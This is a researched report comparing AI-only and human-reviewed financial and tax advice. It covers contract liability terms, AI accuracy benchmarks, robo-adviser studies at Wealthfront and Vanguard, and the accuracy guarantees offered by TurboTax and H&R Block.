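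The contract only partly limits what M1 would have to pay. It excludes indirect losses such as lost profits but not direct losses, and the extra $450 of tax is probably direct. If the newer fund later rose by $2,000, the client's missed gain would look more like a lost profit. The exclusion doesn't apply to fraud, gross negligence or a material breach of the contract, or to rights under federal securities law. Barnes told Cohen that M1's clients have the same remedies as clients of any SEC-registered adviser.

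Those remedies are weaker than they sound. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Investment Advisers Act, the federal law behind the fiduciary duty, only to cancel the contract and recover what they paid under it. A client who pays no advisory fee therefore has nothing to recover under the Act. To get the $450, the client would have to rely mainly on state law, for example by claiming breach of contract, and M1's contract specifies Illinois law.

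The claim would go to individual arbitration, normally in Chicago. Few people would hire a lawyer or fly there to recover $450. If the same fault cost 1,000 clients $450 each, they would have $450,000 at stake and good reason to share a lawyer, but the contract bars class actions. It also suspends arbitration for people who belong to a class action already before a court, which might let them pursue the claim together there. Arbitrators usually don't have to explain their decisions, so other clients might learn little about what M1 owes them, even from a successful claim.

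The SEC can pursue losses that are too small for individual clients to chase, as it did with Schwab. Without such a case, the contract divides the main losses roughly like this:

| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A suitable investment falls in value | The client |
| M1 Advisor gives a wrong recommendation about investments held at M1 | The client, unless the client proves that M1 failed in its duty |
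| M1 Advisor gives wrong guidance about investments held elsewhere | The client, since M1 accepts no fiduciary duty for these |
| The service fails when the client needs it | Usually the client |
| M1's affiliated broker mishandles an order | The client or the broker, after a separate arbitration |

The third row could involve the most money. For many Americans, a workplace retirement plan is their largest investment, and whether to move it to a new provider after changing jobs is one of their biggest financial decisions. M1 treats what its AI tells clients about such a move as education, not a recommendation. M1 also has a conflict of interest, because its affiliated broker earns money from clients' trades and uninvested cash. M1 Advisory's *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary* (2026) discloses that clients must use this broker and that the arrangement brings revenue to the group.

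### How often AI gets money questions wrong

The most widely quoted figure is that AI models answer 57% of financial questions incorrectly. It comes from Saturn, a British company that sells technology to more than 750 financial advice firms and so has a commercial interest in showing that consumers can't rely on ordinary chatbots. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each, on subjects such as debt, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The 57% figure excludes one retired model.

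| Group | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5, paid) | 39% |
| All models, easiest questions | 46% |
| All models, hard questions | 88% |

Saturn applied a severe standard, failing any answer that lacked a required figure, rule, warning or deadline. If an answer needs five items and a model gets each right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 44% of the time, close to the 43% pass rate that Saturn reported. More than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers.

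An omitted deadline may cost as much as a wrong one, and a reader is less likely to notice it. But "57% wrong" suggests that most answers contain a false statement, which is not what Saturn measured. Randall also reports no scores for human advisers on the same questions, so the test can't show how much a Reviewed tier would add.

In an older test, the error rate was either 6% or 35%, depending on whether incomplete or misleading answers counted as errors. Investing in the Web, a site that reviews brokers, put 100 financial questions to ChatGPT Search. *Money* reported that 65% of the answers were correct, 29% were incomplete or misleading and 6% were wrong. Davis (2025), in *‘Well-Recognized Issues’*, reported the result as 35% wrong or misleading.

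Calculation matters more than completeness for a question like the one about the two funds. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave language models all the information needed to calculate 51 American tax returns. The models repeatedly used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. Bock and colleagues, who work for the tax software company Column Tax, concluded that language models should pass the calculations to a conventional tax calculator. The models they tested are well over a year old, so the errors are probably rarer now, but using a calculator is still sensible and doesn't require a human reviewer.

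None of these tests covered M1 Advisor. It adds the client's account data, a library of investment knowledge and compliance rules to the underlying models. These additions could remove many of the errors or only a few. Barnes says M1 scores every new model for accuracy, suitability and compliance before release. The client contract gives no error rate, so a client cannot work out the remaining risk.

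Independent research is more favourable to AI advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write the questions they would ask a chatbot about saving and investing. They gave these questions to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed its advice every year of adulthood. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They also held diversified share funds and moved towards safer investments after 45. They did better on all these counts than the survey respondents were actually doing.

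The advice was weaker on detail. It let portfolios drift when they needed rebalancing, and told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. Questions written by people with low financial literacy also led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than questions from people with high literacy, with income and investment returns held equal, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026). Some of that gap reflects more cautious portfolios, which may suit some people. But a good human adviser would ask about whatever the client forgot to mention, and the people who most need this are the least likely to be able to afford it.

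These results are compatible with Saturn's. An answer can lack two of the details that Saturn required and still lead someone to move money from a poor savings account into a sensible fund. For a client who would otherwise have had no advice, the gain from that move could easily exceed the $450 lost on the tax question, but a client who already had a sensible portfolio would have only the loss.

### Other AI-only advisers

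M1 has several competitors. Astor sends AI advice by text message for $15 a month (Roberts, 2026, *A startup called Astor plugs into your brokerage account*). Origin launched at $1 for the first year and $99 after that (*The Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*, 2025). Era, in San Francisco, has also filed to become a registered adviser without human advisers. Range employs human advisers and plans to replace them with AI, unlike firms that add people as an upgrade.

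| Service | Yearly fee on $1,000 | On $10,000 | On $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Advisor, until the end of 2027 | $36 | $0 | $0 |
| Origin, after the first year | $99 | $99 | $99 |
| Astor | $180 | $180 | $180 |

As with Schwab's planner service, the flat fees cost small savers the largest share of their balance. Removing the human adviser eliminates the minimum balance, but someone with $1,000 may still do better with a free chatbot and one low-cost fund.

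A free chatbot, however, comes with less legal protection. M1's *What is an AI financial advisor?* points out that a registered adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, while an unregistered software provider owes them no adviser's duty. The comparison is fair, though M1 has a clear interest in making it. A client with a weak claim against M1 is still better placed than someone who relied on the same wrong answer from a general chatbot.

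### What the SEC has said

The SEC has no separate set of rules for AI advice. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, including AI. Its examination priorities for 2026 mention AI, and the passage quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) concerns "training and security controls". Examiners have reportedly been asking firms how they supervise employees who use AI, but as of November 2026 the SEC had announced no fines over this. All of this concerns human advisers who use AI at work, not AI that advises clients directly. The 2017 staff guidance on robo-advisers still seems to be the closest thing to instructions for AI that does.

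Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to explain the agency's view of advice and trading by AI agents, and are also concerned about the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Developers' accountability matters to M1's clients because M1 remains the fiduciary whichever company's model it uses, but disclaims responsibility, as far as the law allows, if a supplier changes a model and the service gets worse. Trading by AI agents would increase clients' risk further. In the example of the two funds, the client could have checked the purchase dates before placing the order, but an AI with permission to trade could have sold the wrong fund before the client saw the recommendation.

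## What happened to clients: studies at Vanguard and Wealthfront

M1 Advisor is too new for anyone to know how its clients have fared. Older robo-advisers have years of records on deposits, trades and calls, and economists have studied two American firms, Wealthfront and Vanguard, in detail. Wealthfront offered no human adviser, so its data help show whether a Base tier is better than managing alone. Vanguard's clients had human advisers as well as an algorithm, so its data help show what the advisers added.

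### Wealthfront cuts its minimum

On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront cut its minimum account size from $5,000 to $500. It charged no management fee on accounts under $10,000, so the minimum was the main barrier for small savers. About 37% of Americans had less than $5,000 in liquid assets (cash, savings, shares and funds), and for the median American, $5,000 was 30% of their liquid assets.

Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, treated the sudden change as a natural experiment. They obtained Wealthfront's weekly deposit records from December 2014 to February 2016 and grouped clients by their place in the national wealth distribution. They defined the middle class as the second and third fifths, people with roughly $1,000 to $42,000 in wealth. This group made up about 15% of clients who joined before the cut and 31% of those who joined after it, a 107% increase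 in its share.

Robo-advice was growing anyway, so Reher and Sokolinski compared middle-class clients with wealthier ones, whom the old minimum had hardly affected. Among everyone who joined during the period, middle-class clients were about 15 percentage points more likely than wealthier ones to have joined after the cut. The deposits also suggest that the minimum was the cause. Before July 2015, more than half of middle-class clients opened their account with exactly $5,000. That cluster disappeared immediately after the cut, and most new middle-class clients deposited less than the old minimum. The data also show that 98% of the new clients kept their accounts open to the end of the period studied, so few were just trying the service out.

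The poorest fifth did not respond. They had less than $1,000 each, so even the new minimum would have taken at least half of their savings. The total number of clients rose by only about 13%, because most of Wealthfront's clients were already well off.

To estimate what new clients gained, Reher and Sokolinski compared 1,913 portfolios that people had chosen for themselves with the ones Wealthfront would have given them. The Wealthfront portfolios spread risk much better and had an expected return about 2 percentage points higher. Using these differences in a model of lifetime saving, Reher and Sokolinski found that the lower minimum was worth 0.8% of lifetime consumption to the average new client, which is equivalent to an extra $320 a year for someone who spends $40,000 a year.

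| New client | Gain in lifetime consumption | On spending of $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 0.6% | $240 |
| Average | 0.8% | $320 |
| Over 55 | 1.7% | $680 |

Older clients gained more because many younger ones would have saved $5,000 within a few years and joined anyway.

These gains come from a model, not from observed increases in clients' wealth. The model also assumes that the software runs each portfolio as designed, so it doesn't account for errors. But the study is good evidence that an unreviewed service can be better than nothing for people with modest savings. It also shows how sensitive access is to fixed costs. If a rule had required Wealthfront to spend even $60 a year on human review of each account, or 12% of a $500 balance, the firm would have had a strong reason to bring back the higher minimum.

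### Smaller savers in France

*Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) studied people with less money than most robo-advisers' clients. In August 2017 a large French asset manager added a robo-adviser to the savings plans it runs for employers. The median employee in the study had €12,918 in their plan. The software proposed a mix of funds and sent an alert if the employee's portfolio drifted too far from it, but employees could ignore both.

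Bianchi and Brière compared 14,635 people who subscribed with a sample of those who began signing up but didn't subscribe. They estimate that the service reduced the gap in returns between richer and poorer investors by 37%, and the gap between older and younger ones by 74%. Poorer employees were more likely to subscribe, and the software moved more of their money into shares, so some of their extra return came from taking more risk. *Augmenting investment decisions robo advice*, an earlier study of employee savings plans, found that users' returns rose even after adjusting for risk, which suggests that added risk doesn't explain the whole increase.

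The same service opened a gap between men's and women's returns. Women's had been about the same as men's, or slightly higher, but afterwards men's were 0.48% higher. The software didn't take sex into account, but it rated women as less tolerant of risk based on their questionnaires. It therefore proposed fewer shares for them, even though they had previously held about as much in shares as men. Women were also half as likely to subscribe when the software proposed more shares.

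It is hard to say whether this was a mistake. Many women may have wanted the safer portfolio they got, but if the questionnaire measured their risk tolerance incorrectly, thousands got the wrong one. In either case, a person who checked one woman's proposal against her answers would have found nothing wrong. Only someone who compared large groups of clients would see the pattern, so finding it is a job for system-level oversight.

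### Who gains from a hybrid service

Vanguard's hybrid service attracted much wealthier people. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) followed more than 55,000 investors who had managed their own money until they joined between 2015 and 2017. Their median portfolio was about $408,000.

The algorithm changed these portfolios a great deal:

| Average across clients | Before joining | After joining |
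|---|---|---|
| Share in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Share in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Share in cash | 19% | 2% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Total risk fell by 15.8%, while expected returns fell only slightly. The Sharpe ratio, which measures how much more an investment returns than a safe one for each unit of risk, rose by 16.1%. Clients also spent about six fewer hours managing their investments, a saving that Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450 a year.

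Cheaper funds saved the median client about $530 a year, but Vanguard's 0.30% advisory fee cost about $1,220, so the client paid about $690 more for lower risk and the time saved. That looks like a reasonable deal for someone who had held a lot of cash or a few risky funds, but a doubtful one for someone who already owned cheap global index funds. Rossi and Utkus found that people who had held few shares, few index funds and few foreign investments gained the most. These people were also more likely to join and less likely to quit.

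*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), an earlier study, found a similar split. It examined a tool that recommended changes to clients' portfolios of individual shares and left clients to place the trades. Investors who were already well diversified gained less from it.

Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, because people chose when to join and might have changed their portfolios anyway. (Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.) The results also can't isolate the human adviser's contribution, since every client got both the adviser and the algorithm. The algorithm chose the investments, so it presumably produced most of the improvement in the portfolios. The adviser explained the plan before the client signed up. In a 2020 draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus wrote that advisers' involvement dramatically increased the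 chance of signing up. In the published version, they say only that it may play a role.

### What Vanguard's advisers changed

A second group of economists studied the advisers separately. Between 2014 and 2018, Vanguard assigned each new client who was getting a dedicated adviser to one who had room for more clients and was free for a first call. It didn't try to match difficult clients with its best advisers, so if one adviser's clients later behaved differently from another's, the advisers were probably the reason.

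Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, rated each adviser by the share of clients who stayed with the service. For each client studied, they based the rating on the adviser's other clients, so that the client's own decision couldn't affect it. Clients of the half of advisers with higher retention quit at a rate of 4.15% a year, compared with 5.68% for the other half. After three years, 90.6% of the first group and 86.8% of the second were still enrolled.

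Advisers mattered more when clients were losing money:

| Client's average return since joining | Quit each month, high-retention advisers | Quit each month, low-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.33% | 0.44% |
| Negative | 0.43% | 0.62% |

An earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), used the direction of the whole stock market instead. It found that high-retention advisers reduced quitting among their clients by about 23% in calm markets, and that these clients were barely more likely to leave after the market fell. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about whether the effect in bad times is stronger for newer or longer-standing clients.

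Vanguard's meeting logs suggest how high-retention advisers kept their clients. They spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for other advisers, and the difference came from meetings they had arranged themselves. They put in this extra time while markets were good, whereas the other advisers' clients had more meetings during downturns, when it was apparently too late to change some of their minds. The other advisers' clients also spent more time on the website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401. When they left, they were more likely to say that they disagreed with the investment approach or wanted to manage their own money. Clients who left high-retention advisers more often complained about cost or performance.

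### Why this measures reassurance

Greig and colleagues also found that advisers had almost no effect on clients' portfolios or returns. The high-retention advisers therefore can't have kept their clients by correcting the algorithm's investment choices. They seem to have explained the service better and made people more comfortable with it. Advisers also helped with matters such as tax and debt and may well have caught some mistakes there, but the study didn't count these.

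Reassurance can save clients money, because a client who panics and sells after a crash may miss the recovery. Checking the algorithm would not prevent that. Suppose clients who leave earn 1 percentage point a year less on their own (an invented figure). A client with $480,000, about the median in this study, would then lose $4,800 a year by leaving. By the third year, the better advisers had kept an extra 3.8% of clients, so the benefit averages about $180 per client in that year.

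Greig and colleagues estimate a far larger benefit. In their model, moving from a low-retention adviser to a high-retention one is worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6% of their initial wealth, or about $46,000 at the median. Nearly all of this comes from clients liking the service more, for reasons unrelated to returns. Giving clients of low-retention advisers as much confidence in the algorithm's performance as clients of high-retention advisers have would be worth only about 0.4% of their wealth. The researchers infer how much clients like the service from their decisions to stay or quit, and $46,000 seems a lot to infer from a difference of 1.5 percentage points a year.

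All of these figures compare better advisers with worse ones. Greig and colleagues point out that they had no experiment in which some clients got a human adviser and others got none. Having an adviser could be worth much more than the difference between two advisers, or clients might do nearly as well with good software alone.

The benefit of persuading clients to stay also depends on what they hold. Vanguard's clients mostly held cheap index funds, so staying was probably wise. A planner with the same skills at Schwab before 2019 could have persuaded clients to keep portfolios that held too much cash.

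### Bankers who reviewed an AI's advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study at one of Germany's largest savings banks, comes closest to testing reviewed advice against unreviewed advice. The researchers trained an AI model to predict which personal loans borrowers would fail to repay, and it was right 73% of the time. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, saw the AI's risk rating, and gave a final recommendation on whether to invest. Each banker spent about ten minutes on the whole task and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

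The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time, but their accuracy differed by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Since the only choices were to invest or not, one side had to be right whenever they disagreed. So in every 100 recommendations, the bankers must have corrected roughly 15 of the AI's errors and replaced roughly 15 of its right answers with wrong ones. The residual-risk formula doesn't count these new errors, which cancelled out the benefit of the corrections.

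Next, the researchers gave customers at two branches €100 to invest in each of ten loans. Customers made a first decision alone and a second after receiving advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to advice from the AI, advice from a banker working with the AI, or the same banker's advice with no mention of the AI. The analysis covers 130 people.

Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew that a banker had worked on it with the AI. On the four loans for which both sources gave identical advice, customers still followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without, so better advice from the bankers doesn't explain the difference. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference. A follow-up online experiment, in which everyone received identical advice, suggested that emotional trust in the adviser was the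 main reason.

Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher with the banker involved. The estimate uses a logarithmic measure, which gives heavy weight to the worst outcomes, so it doesn't mean 45% more money in total. Customers gained because most of the advice was correct (seven of the ten recommendations in both groups). If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, following it 15.5 percentage points more often produces about six extra good decisions per hundred when 70% of the advice is right, but about three extra bad ones when only 40% is right.

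A human reviewer can therefore increase the harm from a bad AI system by raising customers' trust without improving accuracy. Customers in this experiment had no way to tell whether their reviewer improved accuracy.

### Human advisers' own mistakes

The bankers were paid for accuracy, but many advisers are not. Reher and Sokolinski list studies in which human advisers made impulsive recommendations, went along with clients' biases, gave very similar advice to different people, or recommended worse products that paid commissions. These problems limit how well an adviser's review can protect clients. An adviser who believes in buying last year's best fund won't correct an AI that recommends it, and one who earns a commission on an expensive fund may replace a sensible recommendation with a worse one.

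Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy compared 190 professional advisers with nine language models. Each adviser and model recommended one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that the advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients. Most models were too cautious and responded less to differences between clients, though some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers did.

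In the study's projections, £100,000 grew to £230,700 over 20 years under the average adviser's recommendation and to £189,100 under the most cautious model's. A 1% annual fee would reduce the adviser's figure to £190,300, almost eliminating the advantage. A 0.30% fee, like Vanguard's, would leave the client with about £218,000. So even if a person gives better advice, whether it is worth paying for depends heavily on the fee. But the clients were imaginary and the advisers worked separately from the AI, so the study can't show how well they would have corrected its recommendations.

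People don't reliably prefer the adviser that is better for them. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice (2025)* describes three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when people could choose an adviser before seeing any advice, most chose the professional. So a company can probably sell a human upgrade to people who would have been happier with the AI's advice.

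Some clients may also tell a human adviser less. A paper quoted in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* found that people were less willing to consult a financial adviser about frivolous spending than about a medical emergency, because they feared the adviser's judgment. If a client never mentions a credit card debt, the adviser can't point out that the AI's investment plan ignores it.

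### The missing study

No published study appears to have randomly assigned clients to reviewed or unreviewed advice about their own finances and then counted the errors that reached them. Yang and colleagues came close, but their customers all chose among the same ten loans, and the number of errors in the advice was fixed in advance.

The results from Wealthfront and Vanguard may not carry over to an AI that answers any question a client types. Wealthfront's software had 20 risk scores, each leading to one portfolio of ten funds, and most of Vanguard's clients ended up on one of two investment paths. A firm can examine that many portfolios before selling any, but it can't examine every answer a language model might give. Both services also placed trades automatically, which Rossi and Utkus consider crucial because people often ignore even good advice. M1's clients place their own trades,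 so they may neglect a good recommendation.

A better trial would randomly divide an AI adviser's clients into three groups. The first would get the AI's answers directly. The second would get answers that a qualified adviser had checked and, if necessary, corrected, but wouldn't be told about the review. The third would get the same review and be told about it. All clients would agree at the start that a person might or might not check their answers. Comparing the first and second groups would measure the effect of correcting errors, and comparing the second and third would measure the effect of reassurance. A fourth group could get human review only for the riskiest answers, to test whether this achieves most of the benefit for less money.

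Independent experts would grade the answers without knowing which group each answer came from. For reviewed answers, they would also grade the AI's original draft to count the errors the reviewer fixed, missed and introduced. The researchers would then follow clients' accounts for a year or more, since a wrong answer costs a client nothing if the client ignores it.

If the AI got 4% of answers wrong and review halved that rate, about 1,100 answers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a drop in ruinous answers from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would take about 47,000 answers per group, and somewhat more if many came from the same clients.

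M1 would struggle to run this trial while it relies on the internet adviser exemption, because its staff aren't allowed to change a recommendation. Range could run it more easily by replacing its human advisers with AI for a random half of its clients first and publishing what happens to both halves.

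## Tax software: paying for an expert to check the return

A tax return is easier to check than investment advice because the rules usually give one right answer, to the dollar. American taxpayers have to work out that answer themselves or pay someone else to. Two of the best-known tax preparation companies, Intuit (which makes TurboTax) and H&R Block, sell software with an AI assistant and charge more for a human expert. Their contracts specify who pays for which mistakes.

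### What the expert does at each price

TurboTax's cheapest tier is Do It Yourself. The customer answers the software's questions, an AI assistant called Intuit Assist explains anything unclear, and an automatic scan looks for errors before the customer files. This tier is free for simple returns, and TurboTax estimates that roughly 37% of taxpayers qualify.

Expert Assist costs $79 to $209. The customer still fills in the return but can ask tax experts unlimited questions by phone, chat or video. An expert can also review the whole return before the customer files it. The customer apparently has to request this review, so some may pay for the tier and still file an unreviewed return. In the top tier, Expert Full Service, an expert prepares, signs and files the return.

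H&R Block includes live expert help and its own chatbot, AI Tax Assist, in its paid software. H&R Block's *File online taxes with confidence* lists that software at $65, $105 or $130, depending on the customer's finances, plus $49 for each state return. Tax Pro Review, a check of the finished return, costs extra. Money Crashers lists it at $75 on the free tier, $65 on the $65 tier and $95 on the $105 and $130 tiers.

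| Simple federal return | TurboTax | H&R Block |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | $0 | $0 |
| Software plus an expert's review | From $79 | $75 |
| Full preparation by a person | From $200, discounted to $100 | From $89 |

People with the simplest returns pay $10 more for H&R Block's review than people on the next tier up, and the reviewer's time can't explain the difference. They can also have a person prepare the whole return for only $14 more than the review, before any state fee. Perhaps checking a simple return properly takes almost as long as preparing it, or H&R Block charges what it thinks free users will pay.

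The Base tier is also getting cheaper for people with complicated returns. In October 2026 Intuit relaunched a separate product, Credit Karma Tax, which charges nothing for a federal return and $15 for a state return, however complex the customer's taxes (Bramwell, 2026, *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*). Customers prepare their own returns with help from AI tools, and the service can fill in parts of the return from financial data it already holds (Bacudo, 2026, *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*). A landlord or freelancer who would have paid for TurboTax can now file a federal return for free, so an expert's help looks more expensive by comparison.

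Even the experts check less than their customers may assume. Under Intuit's terms of service (2026), experts work only from the information the customer provides. They may ask for clarification but won't independently verify it. An expert can notice that a deduction looks odd for the customer's job, but can't know about income the customer forgot to mention.

### What the guarantees pay for

The taxpayer signs the return under penalty of perjury and owes the tax, no matter who makes a mistake on it. Both companies advertise guaranteed 100% accuracy, but their guarantees cover only some of the costs beyond the tax itself.

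For software users, Intuit reimburses penalties and interest caused solely by a calculation error. It won't pay if the customer entered or categorized something incorrectly, and it never pays the additional tax. The customer has to notify Intuit within 30 days of the penalty or interest charge. The customer initially needs to submit only a copy of the official notice, according to TurboTax's *What documents do I need to submit a claim*, but the company may then request their tax data file and wage forms.

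The guarantee on calculations probably doesn't cover a wrong answer from the AI assistant. If the assistant misstates a rule and the customer answers the software's questions based on that mistake, the software will still calculate correctly from those answers. Intuit warns in its terms that its digital assistants can be inaccurate, and it makes the customer "solely responsible" for anything that results from using them.

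Customers of the expert tiers get broader cover. Intuit reimburses penalties and interest caused by an expert's mistake in preparing a return, advising on a topic or reviewing a section, though the customer still owes the tax. The upgrade therefore covers errors of judgment as well as arithmetic. If the expert is careless, this cover may be worth more to the customer than the review.

H&R Block follows a similar pattern. Its detailed terms for 2024 returns cover arithmetic errors by the software, mistakes in a Tax Pro Review and incorrect advice that the expert gave in writing, so a customer who relied on a phone call may have no claim. The terms cap reimbursement at $10,000 and exclude errors from automatically imported data. Within 30 days of receiving a notice, the customer must send in the notices, copies of the returns and proof of having paid the penalty. H&R Block's *We guarantee your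 maximum refund. And so much more* repeats the $10,000 cap for software users but lists no cap for people who file with a tax professional. Jackson Hewitt reimburses up to $20,000 in penalties and interest for returns its staff prepare, but its *Lifetime Accuracy Guarantee* excludes its online product.

H&R Block sells cover for the tax itself through its Peace of Mind plan, an add-on for people who file with one of its professionals. The plan reimburses up to $6,000 of additional tax caused by the company's error (H&R Block's *Avoid the stress of an IRS audit with Peace of Mind®*). In 2003 H&R Block settled with about 40 states, whose attorneys general said it had added a $22 fee for the plan to customers' bills without first getting their consent. The company denied breaking the law (the Florida Attorney General's *States settle with H&R Block*). Some years later, a Florida couple asked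 Good Morning America for help after the local office couldn't resolve their claim for about $10,000, which they said the company owed them under the plan and the standard guarantee.

### One wrongly claimed credit

Suppose a divorced father pays more than half of his son's living costs, but the boy lives mostly with his mother. The father asks whether he can claim the Child Tax Credit, worth up to $2,200 for 2025. He can't, because the mother hasn't signed the form that would release the claim to him. But he hears that paying most of the costs is enough, so he claims the credit and gets $2,200 too much.

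A year later the IRS, the federal tax agency, finds the error. It asks for the $2,200 back, adds a 20% penalty for carelessness ($440) and charges interest at an assumed 7% ($154). The total is $2,794.

| How the father filed | Fee | Company pays | Father pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboTax Free Edition; the AI assistant gave the wrong answer | $0 | $0 | $2,794 |
| TurboTax Expert Assist; the expert gave the wrong answer | $79 | $594 | $2,200 |
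| TurboTax Expert Assist; he told the expert that his son lived with him | $79 | $0 | $2,794 |
| H&R Block free tier with Tax Pro Review; the reviewer knew the facts and missed the error | $75 | $594 | $2,200 |
| H&R Block full preparation; the preparer erred | From $89 | $594 | $2,200 |
| H&R Block full preparation with Peace of Mind; the preparer erred | From $89, plus the add-on | $2,794 | $0, then about $264 in income tax |

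The IRS treats someone else's payment of a person's tax as income to that person, as H&R Block's *Peace of Mind® Terms and Conditions* warned buyers of the plan for 2022 returns. The $264 in the last row is the father's 12% tax on that income.

Most guarantees leave him to repay the $2,200, which is the largest part of the bill. He was never entitled to that money, so repaying it only puts him where a correct return would have. With Peace of Mind he ends up better off than if nobody had made a mistake. His real loss is the $594, plus the trouble of finding $2,200 that he has probably spent, which could be serious for a low-income family.

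An expert who catches this error therefore saves him $594, so a $79 fee pays for itself only if it cuts his chance of such a penalty by at least 13 percentage points. If he had instead failed to claim a $2,200 credit he was owed, the fee would need to raise his chance of getting the credit by only 3.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Expert review looks more valuable for finding missed credits than for preventing excessive claims, especially since the IRS never notices many of the excessive ones.

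The guarantees are weakest for missed credits. If a customer finds one by redoing the return another way and files an amended version, TurboTax refunds its fee, or pays $30 if the customer filed free. The customer can usually still get the $2,200 from the IRS within about three years, but has to discover the error first, and people who don't know they qualify for a credit rarely look for it.

A preparer who signs the return has one more reason to get the father's case right. Federal rules require paid preparers, but not chatbots, to ask about a client's eligibility for this credit and keep a record of the answers. The IRS can fine preparers more than $600 for each failure to do so.

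### How accurate are the AI assistants?

In the best-known test of the companies' chatbots, in March 2024, *Washington Post* technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked each one 16 questions with help from two tax professionals. Fowler (2024) reported in *TurboTax and H&R Block's AI chatbots are giving bad tax advice* that Intuit Assist failed on more than half, mostly by giving irrelevant answers. After Intuit changed how the chatbot chose its answers, it was still unhelpful on a quarter of the questions. H&R Block's assistant gave unhelpful answers to more than 30%.

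One question was about a daughter who leaves California for college in Arizona. Intuit Assist offered general material on renters' credits and filing extensions, while H&R Block's assistant wrongly said that she would have to file in both states, according to Thomson Reuters. A confident wrong answer is riskier than an irrelevant one because the customer may use it on the return instead of looking elsewhere. In a disclaimer quoted by WNYC Studios, H&R Block warned users that its assistant was "still learning" and that they should review its responses. Like M1's advice to verify important facts, this warning is hard to follow for someone who doesn't know the answer.

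Both assistants have probably improved a lot since then. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the 2025 or 2026 versions, so customers have no current error rate for products that millions of them use.

More recent tests cover general AI models. In July 2025 the best model that Bock and colleagues tested got 32% of the 51 fairly simple returns completely right, or 52% if errors of up to $5 on a line didn't count. The Child Tax Credit was among the rules that the models reliably got wrong. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, repeated the test in October 2026 with much newer models:

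| Model | Returns completely right | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% |

These scores are surprisingly low for models that can do advanced mathematics. Han and colleagues got much better results by having a model turn each line of the tax forms into a small piece of code, following the official instructions. They ran the code on practice returns, compared every line with the right answer, and had the model rewrite whatever was wrong. They then tested the finished program on the 51 returns, which it had never processed. GPT-6's code got every return right. Code from the two Claude models scored between 73% and 95%, depending on the repair method.

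Money (2026) reported in February that Intuit had tested leading models and also judged them too unreliable for tax preparation. "Right now, we do not feel that LLMs can process taxes," said Keela Robison, the vice president who oversees Intuit's AI work, in an interview quoted in Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*. TurboTax does its calculations with conventional code, so arithmetic errors, the kind its basic guarantee covers, are probably among the rarest. Neither that code nor GPT-6's would have helped the divorced father, because both calculate from the facts the customer enters without checking whether they are true.

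### Is the paid human qualified?

Most US states don't require a licence to prepare tax returns for money. Some preparers are certified public accountants, lawyers or enrolled agents (tax specialists who have usually passed a demanding IRS exam). Many others have no credential and only need to register for an IRS number.

In 2011, the IRS issued rules requiring preparers without credentials, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands, to pass an exam, pay an annual fee and take 15 hours of training a year. Three independent preparers sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rules in *Loving v. IRS* (2014). The IRS had relied on an 1884 law about people who represent others before the Treasury, and the court held that preparing a return isn't representation. It didn't decide whether licensing was a good idea. The preparers' lawyers argued that licensing would push small firms out of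 business to the benefit of large chains. Congress could give the IRS the power to license preparers but has not done so.

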